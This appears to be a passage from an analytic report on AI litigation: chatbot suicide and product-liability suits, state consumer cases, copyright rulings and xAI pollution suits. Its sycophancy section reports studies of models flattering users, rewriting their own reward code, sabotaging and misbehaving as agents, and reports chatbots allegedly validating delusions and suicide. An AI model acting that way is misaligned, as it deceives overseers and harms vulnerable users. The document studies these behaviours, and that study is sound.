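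Lawyers disagree about what Conway decided. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that she found the chatbot to be a product, while a defence-side article on Mondaq describes the question as still open. Her order supports the first reading, but she held that Character.AI is a product only "so far as" Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. She relied partly on a Florida case about a Lyft driver who hit someone, allegedly because the app had distracted him. The injured person could sue over the app's design because the complaint did not concern any idea the app expressed.

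Garcia had complained about both content and design. The content was the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide. Under design, Conway listed the lack of age checks, the lack of ways to report problems or exclude indecent content, and the characters' human mannerisms, such as stuttering and saying "Uhm". A company can add age checks, reporting tools and content filters without changing the model, so only the mannerisms have much to do with how the model behaves.

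Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is harder to classify. It sounds like design because it comes from how a company trains the model, but it appears only in what the model writes. Conway didn't have to decide which it was. OpenAI has been trying to keep courts from reaching the question by calling ChatGPT a service. In one set of cases, it said ChatGPT was dynamic and online, unlike a static, tangible product, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). A plaintiff who fails to establish that ChatGPT is a product can still sue for negligence but has to show that the company was careless.

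### Defect and causation

If the court accepts that the chatbot is a product, the plaintiff then has to show a defect, usually by proving that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that the risks of its design outweigh the benefits. In a case about a pressure cooker, an engineer can compare the latch with a better one. A language model has no comparable part, because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers that the company adjusted in training, and often nobody can say which of them produced a given reply.

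Plaintiffs have tried to get around this by pointing to decisions the company made. An article on Mondaq lists the safer designs that plaintiffs say were available, such as a flat refusal to discuss self-harm or a rule that ends the conversation in a crisis. The article predicts that cases will depend on whether such alternatives were feasible. This is probably right, and it gives plaintiffs a reason to ask for simple rules rather than better training, because a jury can understand a rule and an expert can test it.

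Causation is likely to be the hardest thing for families to prove. A company can point to earlier mental illness, trouble at home, or the user's own efforts to get round its safeguards. It can also argue that most distressed people who use chatbots come to no harm. The family of Mathias Habib, a Lebanese boy who died in April 2026 at 15, anticipated the first two arguments. They say he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family conflict, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). They also say he had used ChatGPT only occasionally, which makes it harder to argue that he was addicted.

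Plaintiffs who survive face a further difficulty in states that require a physical injury for product liability. New York is one, and in December 2025 a federal court there dismissed claims over addiction to online gambling for that reason. Someone who recovered from a delusion without a physical injury might have no case in New York.

### Section 230 and free speech

Technology companies have two defences that makers of household appliances do not. One is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post on it. Conway's order doesn't discuss Section 230. In the social media cases, courts have generally applied it to claims about other people's posts but allowed some claims about a platform's own design. Chatbot companies have a weaker Section 230 defence than social networks because their own models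 write the replies.

The First Amendment is a more serious obstacle. Character Technologies argued that its users have a right to receive what the chatbots write. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, much as a beer seller once challenged a law that stopped young men from buying beer. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. She reasoned that speech expresses something, and that the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model do. She drew on an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had wondered whether a company makes an expressive choice when it leaves a decision to a language model.

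Free-speech groups criticised the judge's reasoning. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls it cursory. EFF (2025), a digital rights group that filed a brief in the case, argued that chatbot output can reflect the expressive choices of developers and users, and that without any protection a government could ban chatbots that criticise it. This is a good reason not to rule that such output is never speech, but it gives little support for dismissing a complaint that an app never checked a child's age.

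The Habib case will test the defence much more severely. His parents allege that over three months ChatGPT led him from the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius to Nietzsche and nihilism, and presented suicide in a harmful way. Books in any library could lead a reader through the same philosophy. A court could, without regulating philosophy, order OpenAI to respond properly when a child asks about killing himself, but an order about how the model may discuss Nietzsche would be hard to defend.

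Conway's ruling might not have lasted. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, warned that early wins like Garcia's could give plaintiffs false hope. No appeal court considered the ruling, because Garcia settled with all the remaining defendants in January 2026. The judge dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Families in Colorado, New York and Texas settled too. The court papers did not disclose the terms, as the Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) noted, so if the companies promised any changes, outsiders can't check whether they made them. ABC 17 News reported that Character.AI and the families' lawyers issued a joint statement about continuing to work on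 youth safety, which commits the company to less than an injunction would.

### Raine and the coordinated cases in California

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide that April. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also allege that OpenAI rushed the safety testing of GPT-4o, the model he used, to release it before a rival Google product. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times.

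Other families also sued, and in November 2025 lawyers asked for one judge to handle the cases. The motion described eight cases, five of them over deaths, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The dead ranged in age from 16 to 48. In February 2026 the court agreed to coordinate twelve cases as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, JCCP 5431. Coordination lets plaintiffs share experts and documents, as people injured by asbestos and opioids did, without deciding whether their claims are valid.

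The group has kept growing. In October 2026 the advocacy organisation Tech Justice Law (2026) announced the Habib case and two more, on behalf of Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who say months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic. Focal News, a local news site, put the total at 33 in *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). As of 1 December, the families were still finding out whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

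Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Both estates sued OpenAI, hers in state court and his in federal court. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the federal case, but he refused in April 2026, Legal Newsline reported. He reasoned that whether the model encourages people to harm others is a somewhat different question from whether it encourages them to harm themselves. Adams is an unusual victim in lawsuits over chatbots because she wasn't using one, and harm to bystanders is closer to what people fear from more capable AI than harm to willing users is.

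Families are seeking more than money. The Raines asked for age checks, parental controls, automatic refusals on self-harm, and an independent monitor to audit OpenAI every quarter. The Habibs want to restrict children's access to ChatGPT until an independent party verifies that it is safe. Hunt had sought much the same for all of Hawaii. The Habibs' request is narrower and is based on a death, which a court can't dismiss as speculative, but it would still let OpenAI sell the same model to adults.

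### The states' claims about safety and children

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed suit in their own state's courts, using the same outside lawyers and many identical passages. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) examines the eight complaints.

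The states mainly accuse OpenAI of deceiving the public, and parents especially, by saying its products were safe when they were not. They also allege that it rushed from one release to the next with too little testing, collected children's data without proper consent, and made too little effort to find out which users were children. They point to sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as signs that OpenAI was trying to make users dependent. Some of the complaints also cover autonomous agents.

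A state's consumer-protection suit avoids several problems that families face. The state generally has to prove that the company said something misleading or treated consumers unfairly, not that a chatbot caused a particular death or that software is a product. As evidence of deception, these suits cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge to put a larger share of its computing power into safety research, a pledge Hunt had wanted a judge to enforce.

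The drawback is that a company can fix a deception without changing its product. OpenAI could stop describing ChatGPT as safe, raise its age rating, and go on training its models as before. It might also become warier of making safety promises. But the states also challenge ChatGPT's design. Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026), in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, stress the allegation that OpenAI designed ChatGPT in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable users to serious risks. If a court accepts that theory, it could order changes to the design. When they wrote in December, all eight suits were less than two months old.

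### What the companies changed

Both companies changed their products while these cases went on, although no court had ordered them to. The dates give a rough indication of why.

| Date | Change | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Character.AI drops its rating as suitable for children of 12 | The company's own plans; Garcia had not yet sued |
| October 2024 | Character.AI announces suicide-prevention resources | Garcia's suit, filed the same day |
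| December 2024 | Character.AI announces a separate model for under-18s | Lawsuits and the publicity around them |
| April 2025 | OpenAI withdraws an update that made GPT-4o more flattering | Publicity; users had mocked it for days |
| September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls | The Raine suit, a month earlier |
| October 2025 | OpenAI retrains ChatGPT's main model to respond better to distress | Mixed: lawsuits, publicity and work already under way |
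| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s | Mixed: lawsuits, regulators' questions and new legislation |
| January 2026 | OpenAI begins estimating users' ages from their behaviour | Mixed: lawsuits and pressure from Congress |
| February 2026 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Mostly its own plans; few users still chose it |

The lawsuits deserve credit for some of these changes. OpenAI introduced parental controls within five weeks of the Raines' complaint, having offered nothing like them before. Character.AI gave up part of its business by barring minors from open-ended chat, though it had not lost a trial. But lawsuits, news coverage and legislation tend to come at the same time, often because the same parents talk to courts, reporters and legislators. Garcia and Matthew Raine both testified to a Senate committee in September 2025, and OpenAI announced its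 plan to estimate users' ages the same day.

California's Companion Chatbot Law took effect in January 2026. It requires companion chatbot companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and it lets injured people sue. The governor signed it in October 2025, so it probably encouraged some changes before it took effect, but it can't explain earlier ones. It has also given families another claim, which the parents of a 13-year-old used in November 2026 when they alleged that Google's chatbot Gemini had helped her plan her suicide, which she did not attempt, according to Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'*.

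Most of these changes control who may use a chatbot or what happens around it, rather than fixing the chatbot itself. They include the changes most clearly due to lawsuits, which are parental controls and suicide-prevention resources. OpenAI's response to the flattering update in April 2025 went further than any of the others in changing how a company trains and tests its models, but no lawsuit prompted it.

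Withdrawing the update can't have fixed whatever Adam Raine's parents say went wrong. He died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before OpenAI released the update, and the company restored the previous version when it withdrew it.

### Sycophancy as a shared cause

Companies train chatbots partly on human approval. People compare pairs of answers or press a thumbs-up button, and the company adjusts the model to produce more of the kinds of answers they liked. People like accurate answers, but they also like agreement and praise, so the model learns to give those too. OpenAI's explanation of the April 2025 failure fits this account. The company said it had added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery.

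People who fear an AI catastrophe recognise this pattern, in which a company wants a model that helps people, can't measure that directly, and rewards approval instead. A more capable system trained the same way might learn to satisfy its supervisors by hiding its mistakes or tampering with the measurements they rely on. On this view, a chatbot that assures a paranoid man that his mother is spying on him shows a minor form of a very serious problem. If so, families who force a company to fix it would also be helping to prevent a catastrophe, even if their lawsuits never mentioned one.

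Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested part of this idea in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained a model on a series of tasks that it could cheat at, starting with flattering a user's political views and ending with altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it a chance to rewrite the code that calculated its own reward, something they had never trained it to do. It did so in 45 of 32,768 trials, while a model without this training never did. Retraining the model to stop flattering and cheating on the easier tasks made the tampering rarer but didn't eliminate it.

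This is the best evidence for a shared cause, although the researchers built the tasks to invite cheating and the rate was tiny. Later evidence is mixed. *Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) found patterns inside small models that correspond to sycophancy, malice and making things up. Training a model on examples of one of these traits sometimes strengthened the others, so they aren't wholly separate. But *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer et al., 2025) found that two forms of sycophancy, agreeing with a user's mistakes and praising the user, have different internal patterns, and that researchers could reduce one without affecting the other. If a company can remove flattery without removing false agreement, it can presumably remove both without changing a model's tendency to deceive its supervisors.

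The most worrying result for the lawsuits comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks, and it went on to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations then made it behave well in conversations, but it continued to misbehave when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools. Families are suing over conversations, so a company that wants to win their cases will fix how its models behave in them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, more than a year after the company withdrew the flattering update and nine months after it retrained ChatGPT to handle distress. Nobody can say what would have happened without those changes, but they weren't enough to prevent the break-in.

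Companies also have a commercial reason to keep their fixes narrow. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that people rated flattering replies as better and were more willing to use the flattering model again. A company under pressure from a lawsuit can protect itself by making its model less agreeable about suicide and delusions while leaving it agreeable about everything else. Damages could make flattery more expensive, but only where it leads to a provable injury.

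A requirement to test models better before release would do more. The Raines, the eight states and the parents in the Gemini case all allege that a company released a model too soon. After the April 2025 failure, OpenAI admitted that some of its testers had felt something was off and that it had released the update anyway because users in trials liked it. It promised to treat problems well beyond flattery, such as deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a future release. That promise is voluntary so far, and several states accuse OpenAI of breaking other promises. If a court made it binding and appointed a monitor of the kind the Raines asked for, it would address a cause these problems share.

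### Users whom OpenAI had already flagged

Another group of lawsuits concerns what a company must do once its own systems have identified a user as dangerous. These cases may be more relevant to catastrophe than sycophancy is.

An anonymous Californian persuaded a judge to keep her ex-boyfriend's ChatGPT account locked. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) reproduces much of her complaint. She alleges that in August 2025 an automated system flagged him for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and deactivated the account, and that a human reviewer restored it the next day, although it contained chats with titles such as "Violence list expansion". She says that when she reported him that November, OpenAI called her report extremely serious and then did nothing.

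On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had closed Van Rootselaar's first account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence but had not told the police. By November, relatives, survivors, the province and the school district had filed 41 suits in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs allege that two employees who reviewed the account saw a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI says the case did not meet its threshold for notifying the police, and that none of the more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

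OpenAI's lawyers argue that it had no duty to warn anyone. OpenAI told the court that it should not have to meet California's standard for psychotherapists, who must act on a patient's credible threats of violence, according to *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026). It has asked the judge to dismiss all 41 cases or, under an earlier motion due for a hearing on 17 December, to let the courts of British Columbia decide them. It has also asked a Florida court to dismiss suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

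A ruling for the plaintiffs would change how companies handle warnings, but not the models themselves. A company would need enough trained reviewers, a clear threshold for calling the police and a record of why it restored an account. It would need the same measures to stop someone who was using a model to plan a biological attack. Unlike a fix for a model's flattery, these measures would carry over from one model to the next.

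Liability of this kind could also backfire, because lawyers for other AI companies may conclude that it is safer not to look for dangers. The plaintiffs' best evidence is that OpenAI looked at these accounts and knew what was in them. In Garcia's case, Conway relied on Google employees' research into the dangers of chatbots in finding it plausible that Google had known about the defect. A court can discourage companies from avoiding such knowledge by holding them responsible for what they should have known as well as for what they did know. A statute could go further and require them to monitor for dangerous use, which an award of damages alone does not do.

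## Copyright lawsuits over training data

An author who sues over training data has an easier start than a family that sues over a death involving a chatbot. The family has to prove that the chatbot caused the death, while copying the author's book without permission is itself the injury, which the company then has to justify. Ellen put such cases first and expected them to restrict the data that larger models need. Copyright owners have since filed dozens of cases against AI developers in the United States. *Bartz v. Anthropic* was the first major one to settle, for a record sum, according to The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*.

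The novelist Andrea Bartz and two non-fiction writers, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in August 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), written by Judge William Alsup, describes how the company acquired its books. In 2021 and 2022 it downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, mostly from the online collections Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. It could have bought books, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid the "legal/practice/business slog". Later the company grew wary of training on pirated books for legal reasons. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. He sent an email or two to major publishers about licences, let the conversations lapse, and bought millions of print books instead, many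 of them second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. Anthropic also kept the pirated files.

Fear of copyright law had therefore changed Anthropic's behaviour six months before these authors sued, but only in where the company got its books. Nothing in Alsup's account suggests that it trained on less text as a result.

### How Alsup applied fair use

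Copyright gives an author the exclusive right to copy her work, and fair use is the main American exception to that right. A judge weighs four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of the work was copied, and the effect on its market. The first factor tends to favor the copier if the copying is transformative, meaning it puts the work to a substantially different use. On 23 June 2025, Judge Alsup applied the factors separately to three sets of copies.

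| Factor | Copies used for training | Scans of bought books | Pirated library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Favours Anthropic | Favours Anthropic | Favours the authors |
| Nature of the work | Favours the authors | Slightly favours the authors | Favours the authors |
| Amount copied | Favours Anthropic | Favours Anthropic | Favours the authors |
| Effect on the market | Favours Anthropic | Neutral | Favours the authors |
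| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

Alsup thought training was about as transformative as a use can be, and compared the model to a reader who learns from books and then writes something new. Anthropic had put filters between the model and the public, so the authors did not claim that Claude gave users copies of their books, which helped the company's case. The authors also argued that AI would flood the market with competing books. Alsup replied that this was no different from complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would lead to more competing books.

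Alsup's ruling on licensing did more damage to Ellen's plan. The authors said that Anthropic's copying deprived them of a new market in licences for AI training. Alsup assumed that such a market could develop, but held that the Copyright Act does not entitle authors to it. By his reasoning, a company that has bought a second-hand copy of a novel can train on it without asking or paying the novelist.

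Alsup also accepted that Anthropic could have trained its models without any books if it had spent more on staff writers, on engineers to improve bad examples of prose, and on electricity for extra rounds of training. So even a complete ban on copyrighted books might have led the company to replace some of the missing data with more computing power. Training would then have been more expensive, but the models would not necessarily have been weaker.

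### What Anthropic paid and destroyed

The pirated library was a much bigger problem for Anthropic. In July 2025 Alsup let the authors sue on behalf of everyone whose registered books were in the two pirate collections, and the final list had 482,460 works. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that a company wilfully infringes, so the theoretical maximum was about $72 billion. A verdict near that amount could have ruined Anthropic, whose revenue run rate (current revenue projected over a full year) was a little over $5 billion in August 2025.

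The two sides settled in August for $1.5 billion, so no jury reached a verdict. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over after Alsup retired, gave final approval on 20 July 2026 in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). The settlement comes to about $3,000 per work, four times the usual minimum of $750. Authors and publishers had claimed 91.3 percent of the works by April. The judge rejected complaints that the sum was too small, partly because an enormous verdict might have violated the company's right to due process and would have taken years to appeal.

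The settlement quickly became less of a burden on Anthropic. When the company signed, it equalled about three and a half months of revenue at the current run rate. Anthropic put its run rate at about $9 billion at the end of 2025, when the settlement equalled two months of revenue, and at over $47 billion in May 2026, when it equalled less than twelve days. These comparisons understate the burden because revenue isn't profit, and a company that spends heavily on computing may have little cash to spare. But the payment schedule also made the settlement easier to bear. According to Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026), a brief by the authors' lawyers, Anthropic pays in four instalments. The last two, of $450 million each, are due in September 2026 and September 2027, or earlier if the company completes a large enough round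 of fundraising, in which case it would have new money from investors.

The settlement also requires Anthropic to destroy the files it took from the two pirate collections and any copies made from them, but it does not require the company to destroy any models. One author asked that Anthropic delete its models and another asked that it stop training on scanned books, but Martínez-Olguín held that both requests went beyond the settlement. Anthropic had stated that the training data for its commercially released models included no part of either collection. Alsup had found, on the evidence before him, that the company used portions of both to train various models. Both statements can be true if those models were never released commercially.

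If Alsup had ruled that the training was not fair use, the authors could have asked him to order the models destroyed. American courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, and Alsup had assumed for the sake of argument that a model contains compressed copies of the books it was trained on. In a 2021 privacy case, the Federal Trade Commission similarly made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete face-recognition models it had developed from users' photos.

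Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports three appeals filed in August, two by law firms over fees and one by an author who objected to the payout and to the exclusion of unregistered books. The appeals could delay payment. About 100 authors and publishers who left the settlement, including the Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel, have sued separately. But people who opted out on time account for only 1,802 works, so even at $150,000 per work, their claims would cost Anthropic about $270 million.

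The settlement required no donations, although Ellen's proposal assumed that AI safety donors should pay for lawsuits because artists and writers could not. The authors' lawyers took the risk themselves, and the judge awarded them $101.6 million, nearly four times the value of the hours they had worked and expected to work. This suggests that commercial lawyers will bring the large American piracy cases anyway, and that donations would do more for cases with no such payout, like the European ones in Ellen's budget.

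### Whether lawsuits have slowed any model

Public evidence does not show that a copyright suit has delayed a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time), forced a company to withdraw one, or made a company train one on less data. Music publishers asked a California judge, Eumi Lee, to bar Anthropic from training on their song lyrics while their case continued. She refused in March 2025 because they had not shown that the training was doing them irreparable harm. Anthropic agreed to keep filters that stop Claude from reproducing lyrics, but these filters do not change the training data.

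Lawsuits have had much more effect on smaller companies. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that used AI for legal research, closed in early 2021 and blamed the cost of defending a case brought by the publisher Thomson Reuters. Suno, which generates songs, settled with Warner Music in November 2025 and agreed to launch licensed models in 2026 and retire its existing ones. Ellen wanted this kind of result, which replaces both a model and the data behind it. But neither company was building general-purpose models that anyone expected to cause a catastrophe.

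Part of the reason is the amount of data involved. If an average book has 100,000 words, the 482,460 works in the Anthropic settlement contain roughly 48 billion words, or about 64 billion tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens. All the books in the settlement would have made up less than half of one percent of that. Quality also matters, and Anthropic's engineers prized books for their good writing. But developers can also reuse text. Muennighoff and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that repeating training data up to four times worked almost as well as using new data.

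A much broader restriction might have a different effect. If courts had required permission for all copyrighted text, including web pages and newspapers, companies would have lost much of their training data and could not practically have replaced it quickly through licensing agreements. Ellen's argument depended on that outcome, but Alsup ruled the other way.

### How a lost case can help developers

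Ellen had warned that a badly prepared case could set a bad precedent, and *Bartz* shows that a well-prepared case can too. Before June 2025, a company that bought and scanned books had to worry that a court might order it to pay thousands of dollars for each title. Alsup's ruling shows such a company how to lower that risk by buying the book, scanning it, destroying the original, keeping the scan inside the company, and stopping the model from reproducing the text for users. A company that does all this could still lose in another court, but authors would find it harder to prove wilful infringement. Without wilfulness, the maximum statutory damages for each work fall from $150,000 to $30,000.

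Anthropic has emphasized the fair-use ruling, which its deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, says "remains the law today", as quoted in the Indian Express. James Rubinowitz, who teaches at Cardozo School of Law, called the fight over fair use "yesterday's war" in the Los Angeles Times' *Judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5-billion settlement with authors* (2026). Both overstate how settled the law is, because a trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges, even in the same courthouse, and the settlement meant that no appeal court reviewed it. The settlement also sets no precedent on piracy, which The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* treats as a relief for the rest of the industry.

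Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, a judge in the same district, ruled for Meta against thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, but he thought that training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. He rejected Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren and took seriously the danger Alsup had dismissed, that AI could flood the market with competing books. Meta won because the authors had barely made this argument and had no good evidence for it. This is very close to the failure Ellen feared. The ruling had limited effect because the case was not a class action, so other authors can still sue Meta with a stronger case.

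Appeal courts' rulings matter more because they bind the trial courts below them. Thomson Reuters' case against Ross was the first on fair use and AI training to reach an appeal court. In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected Ross's fair-use defence because the company had used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing search tool. Ross's appeal went to the Third Circuit, which heard argument that December. That court covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, so its ruling would not bind judges in California or New York, where most of the large AI cases are. Bibas also stressed that Ross's tool did not generate new text, and Alsup relied on this difference to distinguish the case from his own. Even if Thomson Reuters wins completely, chatbot makers might therefore still have a good defence.

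The risk of a bad precedent is a reason to choose cases carefully, but less of a reason not to sue. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* lost their challenge to Anthropic's scanning of books, which had begun before they sued. The case made scanning legally safer, but it also made piracy much more expensive. Someone who mainly wanted less AI scaling could reasonably regard that outcome as a loss.

### Memorised lyrics in Munich

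Ellen expected European law to be stronger, and one German court has gone further than any American judge. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple prompts. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled mostly in GEMA's favour.

European Union law allows companies to copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining (automated analysis), unless the owner has objected. OpenAI relied on this exception. The judges held that it covers copies made to analyse a text, but not a copy that remains in the finished model. They reasoned that the lyrics were fixed in the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, because a user could extract them, and that the model itself was therefore an unlawful copy. They also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible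 for the lyrics that appeared in answers.

Alsup had assumed the same thing about memorisation but still ruled for Anthropic because nothing infringing reached the public. A filter on outputs therefore solves most of the problem under his reasoning, but not under that of the Munich court, which found infringement inside the model itself. The Munich court ordered OpenAI to stop storing and reproducing the lyrics, disclose information about its use of them and pay damages. It also refused the company a six-month grace period.

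In principle this remedy reaches the source of the harm, but it covered only nine songs and two models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and OpenAI could appeal. Developers can also reduce memorisation by removing duplicate texts before training, so the ruling gives them a reason to clean their data, but not necessarily to use less of it. Other European courts may not follow the Munich court. A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled in Getty Images' case against Stability AI that an image generator was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the photographs it was trained on. Getty had already dropped its complaint about the training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. A developer can avoid a country's strict rule on training by training elsewhere, unless that country's courts also treat the finished model as a copy.

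### Costs, licences and disclosure

Defenders of copyright lawsuits can reply that the suits constrain developers even if they don't stop any particular model. Companies now have strong reasons to pay for books, record where their data came from, and be cautious about building datasets from whatever is free. Lawsuits also reveal facts that companies would have kept private. Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser say that Anthropic disclosed its use of Library Genesis and the Pirate Library Mirror only during the case, in which it handed over more than two million pages of documents. Since August 2025 the European Union has also required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data.

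These are real gains for authors and public knowledge, but they are only loosely related to preventing catastrophe. Finding out where a company got its novels does not show a court whether the company tested its model properly. Copyright law also classifies data by who owns it, regardless of how dangerous it is. A licence may let anyone use a paper on making a virus more contagious, while copyright may prevent a company from using a romance novel.

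The cost of licences is more likely to slow companies down. In 2024 HarperCollins licensed some of its non-fiction to Microsoft for a reported $5,000 a title over three years. At that price a million books would cost $5 billion. A start-up could not raise that much, but Anthropic would have earned it in under six weeks at its May 2026 run rate. Second-hand copies cost far less, so Alsup's ruling keeps books affordable for small developers. If the authors had won on training, the largest companies could have bought licences, but their smaller rivals might have had to stop.

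Having fewer developers might reduce the risk of catastrophe, depending on where the danger comes from. They would be easier to supervise and might feel less pressure to rush their releases, one of the root causes that Brauner and Chan identified. But the companies best able to pay are also training the most capable models, and each would still be racing its largest rivals. Higher prices for data would slow them only if they could not pass the cost on to customers or investors. Anthropic's revenue grew roughly fivefold in the five months after 2025 ended, while it was still paying for the books it had pirated.

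## Pollution lawsuits and local limits on data centres

A company can repeat its training data or buy second-hand books, but it can't train a large model without a data centre and the electricity to run it. People living nearby may sue over the data centre's fumes or ask their council to keep it out. Ellen expected that no litigating organisation would concentrate on compute for years. Within about two years, the NAACP, the oldest civil rights organisation in the United States, was threatening to sue over the power supply of one of the world's largest AI data centres.

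### Turbines in Memphis

Musk's company xAI opened its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 2024 and powered much of it with gas turbines. The turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the airways and help form smog, along with fine particles and formaldehyde, a carcinogen. Wittenberg (2025) reported in *Enviros appeal permit for Musk’s xAI turbines* that as many as 35 of them ran for months without pollution controls.

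In June 2025 the NAACP gave xAI 60 days' notice of a suit under the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. The NAACP estimated that 35 turbines with the best controls would emit about 177 tons of nitrogen oxides a year instead of 1,200 to 2,100, according to Bug.hr's *Južnjački aktivisti protiv xAI-ja, budućeg najvećeg AI podatkovnog centra na svijetu*. Controls could therefore have removed at least 85 percent of this pollution without switching off any chips.

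On 2 July, before the 60 days were up, the county health department granted xAI a permit for 15 turbines. The permit required the best available controls by 1 September, Belanger (2025) reported in *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines*. xAI removed the other 20 turbines. In a statement published by the Southern Environmental Law Center (2025), which represents the NAACP, Scott Banbury of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, said the department should have penalised xAI for running turbines without a permit for more than a year. The NAACP and a local group appealed against the permit, but in December the county's air pollution board dismissed the appeal as moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide, according to Action News 5's *Shelby Co. Air Pollution Control Board denies appeal over xAI’s turbine use* (2025).

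### The Southaven lawsuit

By then xAI had installed more turbines less than ten miles away in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a second data centre, Colossus 2, on the Memphis side of the state line. A company executive wrote to Mississippi's environmental regulator about the plan on 25 July 2025. Four days later the regulator replied that xAI needed no air permit because turbines on flatbed trailers were "mobile" and "temporary". The first three arrived on 1 August. According to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), there were 27 by December, with a combined capacity of 495 megawatts. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reported 57 in June 2026, and there were 69 by the end of July.

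The Clean Air Act requires a company to get a permit before it builds a plant that could emit 250 tons a year of a regulated pollutant, and to install the best available pollution controls. The NAACP sued on 14 April 2026. It estimated that the first 27 turbines could emit 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the threshold, as well as 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde. It said only the 14 smallest turbines, which supplied 182 of the 495 megawatts, had selective catalytic reduction, a system that converts nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water.

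As xAI added turbines, the NAACP raised its estimate of the plant's potential emissions to more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. No court has tested these figures. xAI says local air quality still meets federal standards.

The Act lets private citizens sue polluters, and the NAACP's members could describe the kind of injury that Hunt lacked in Hawaii. One member, a nurse, rents a house less than a mile from the turbines. She breathes their fumes when she waters her plants and wears earplugs at night to sleep through the noise.

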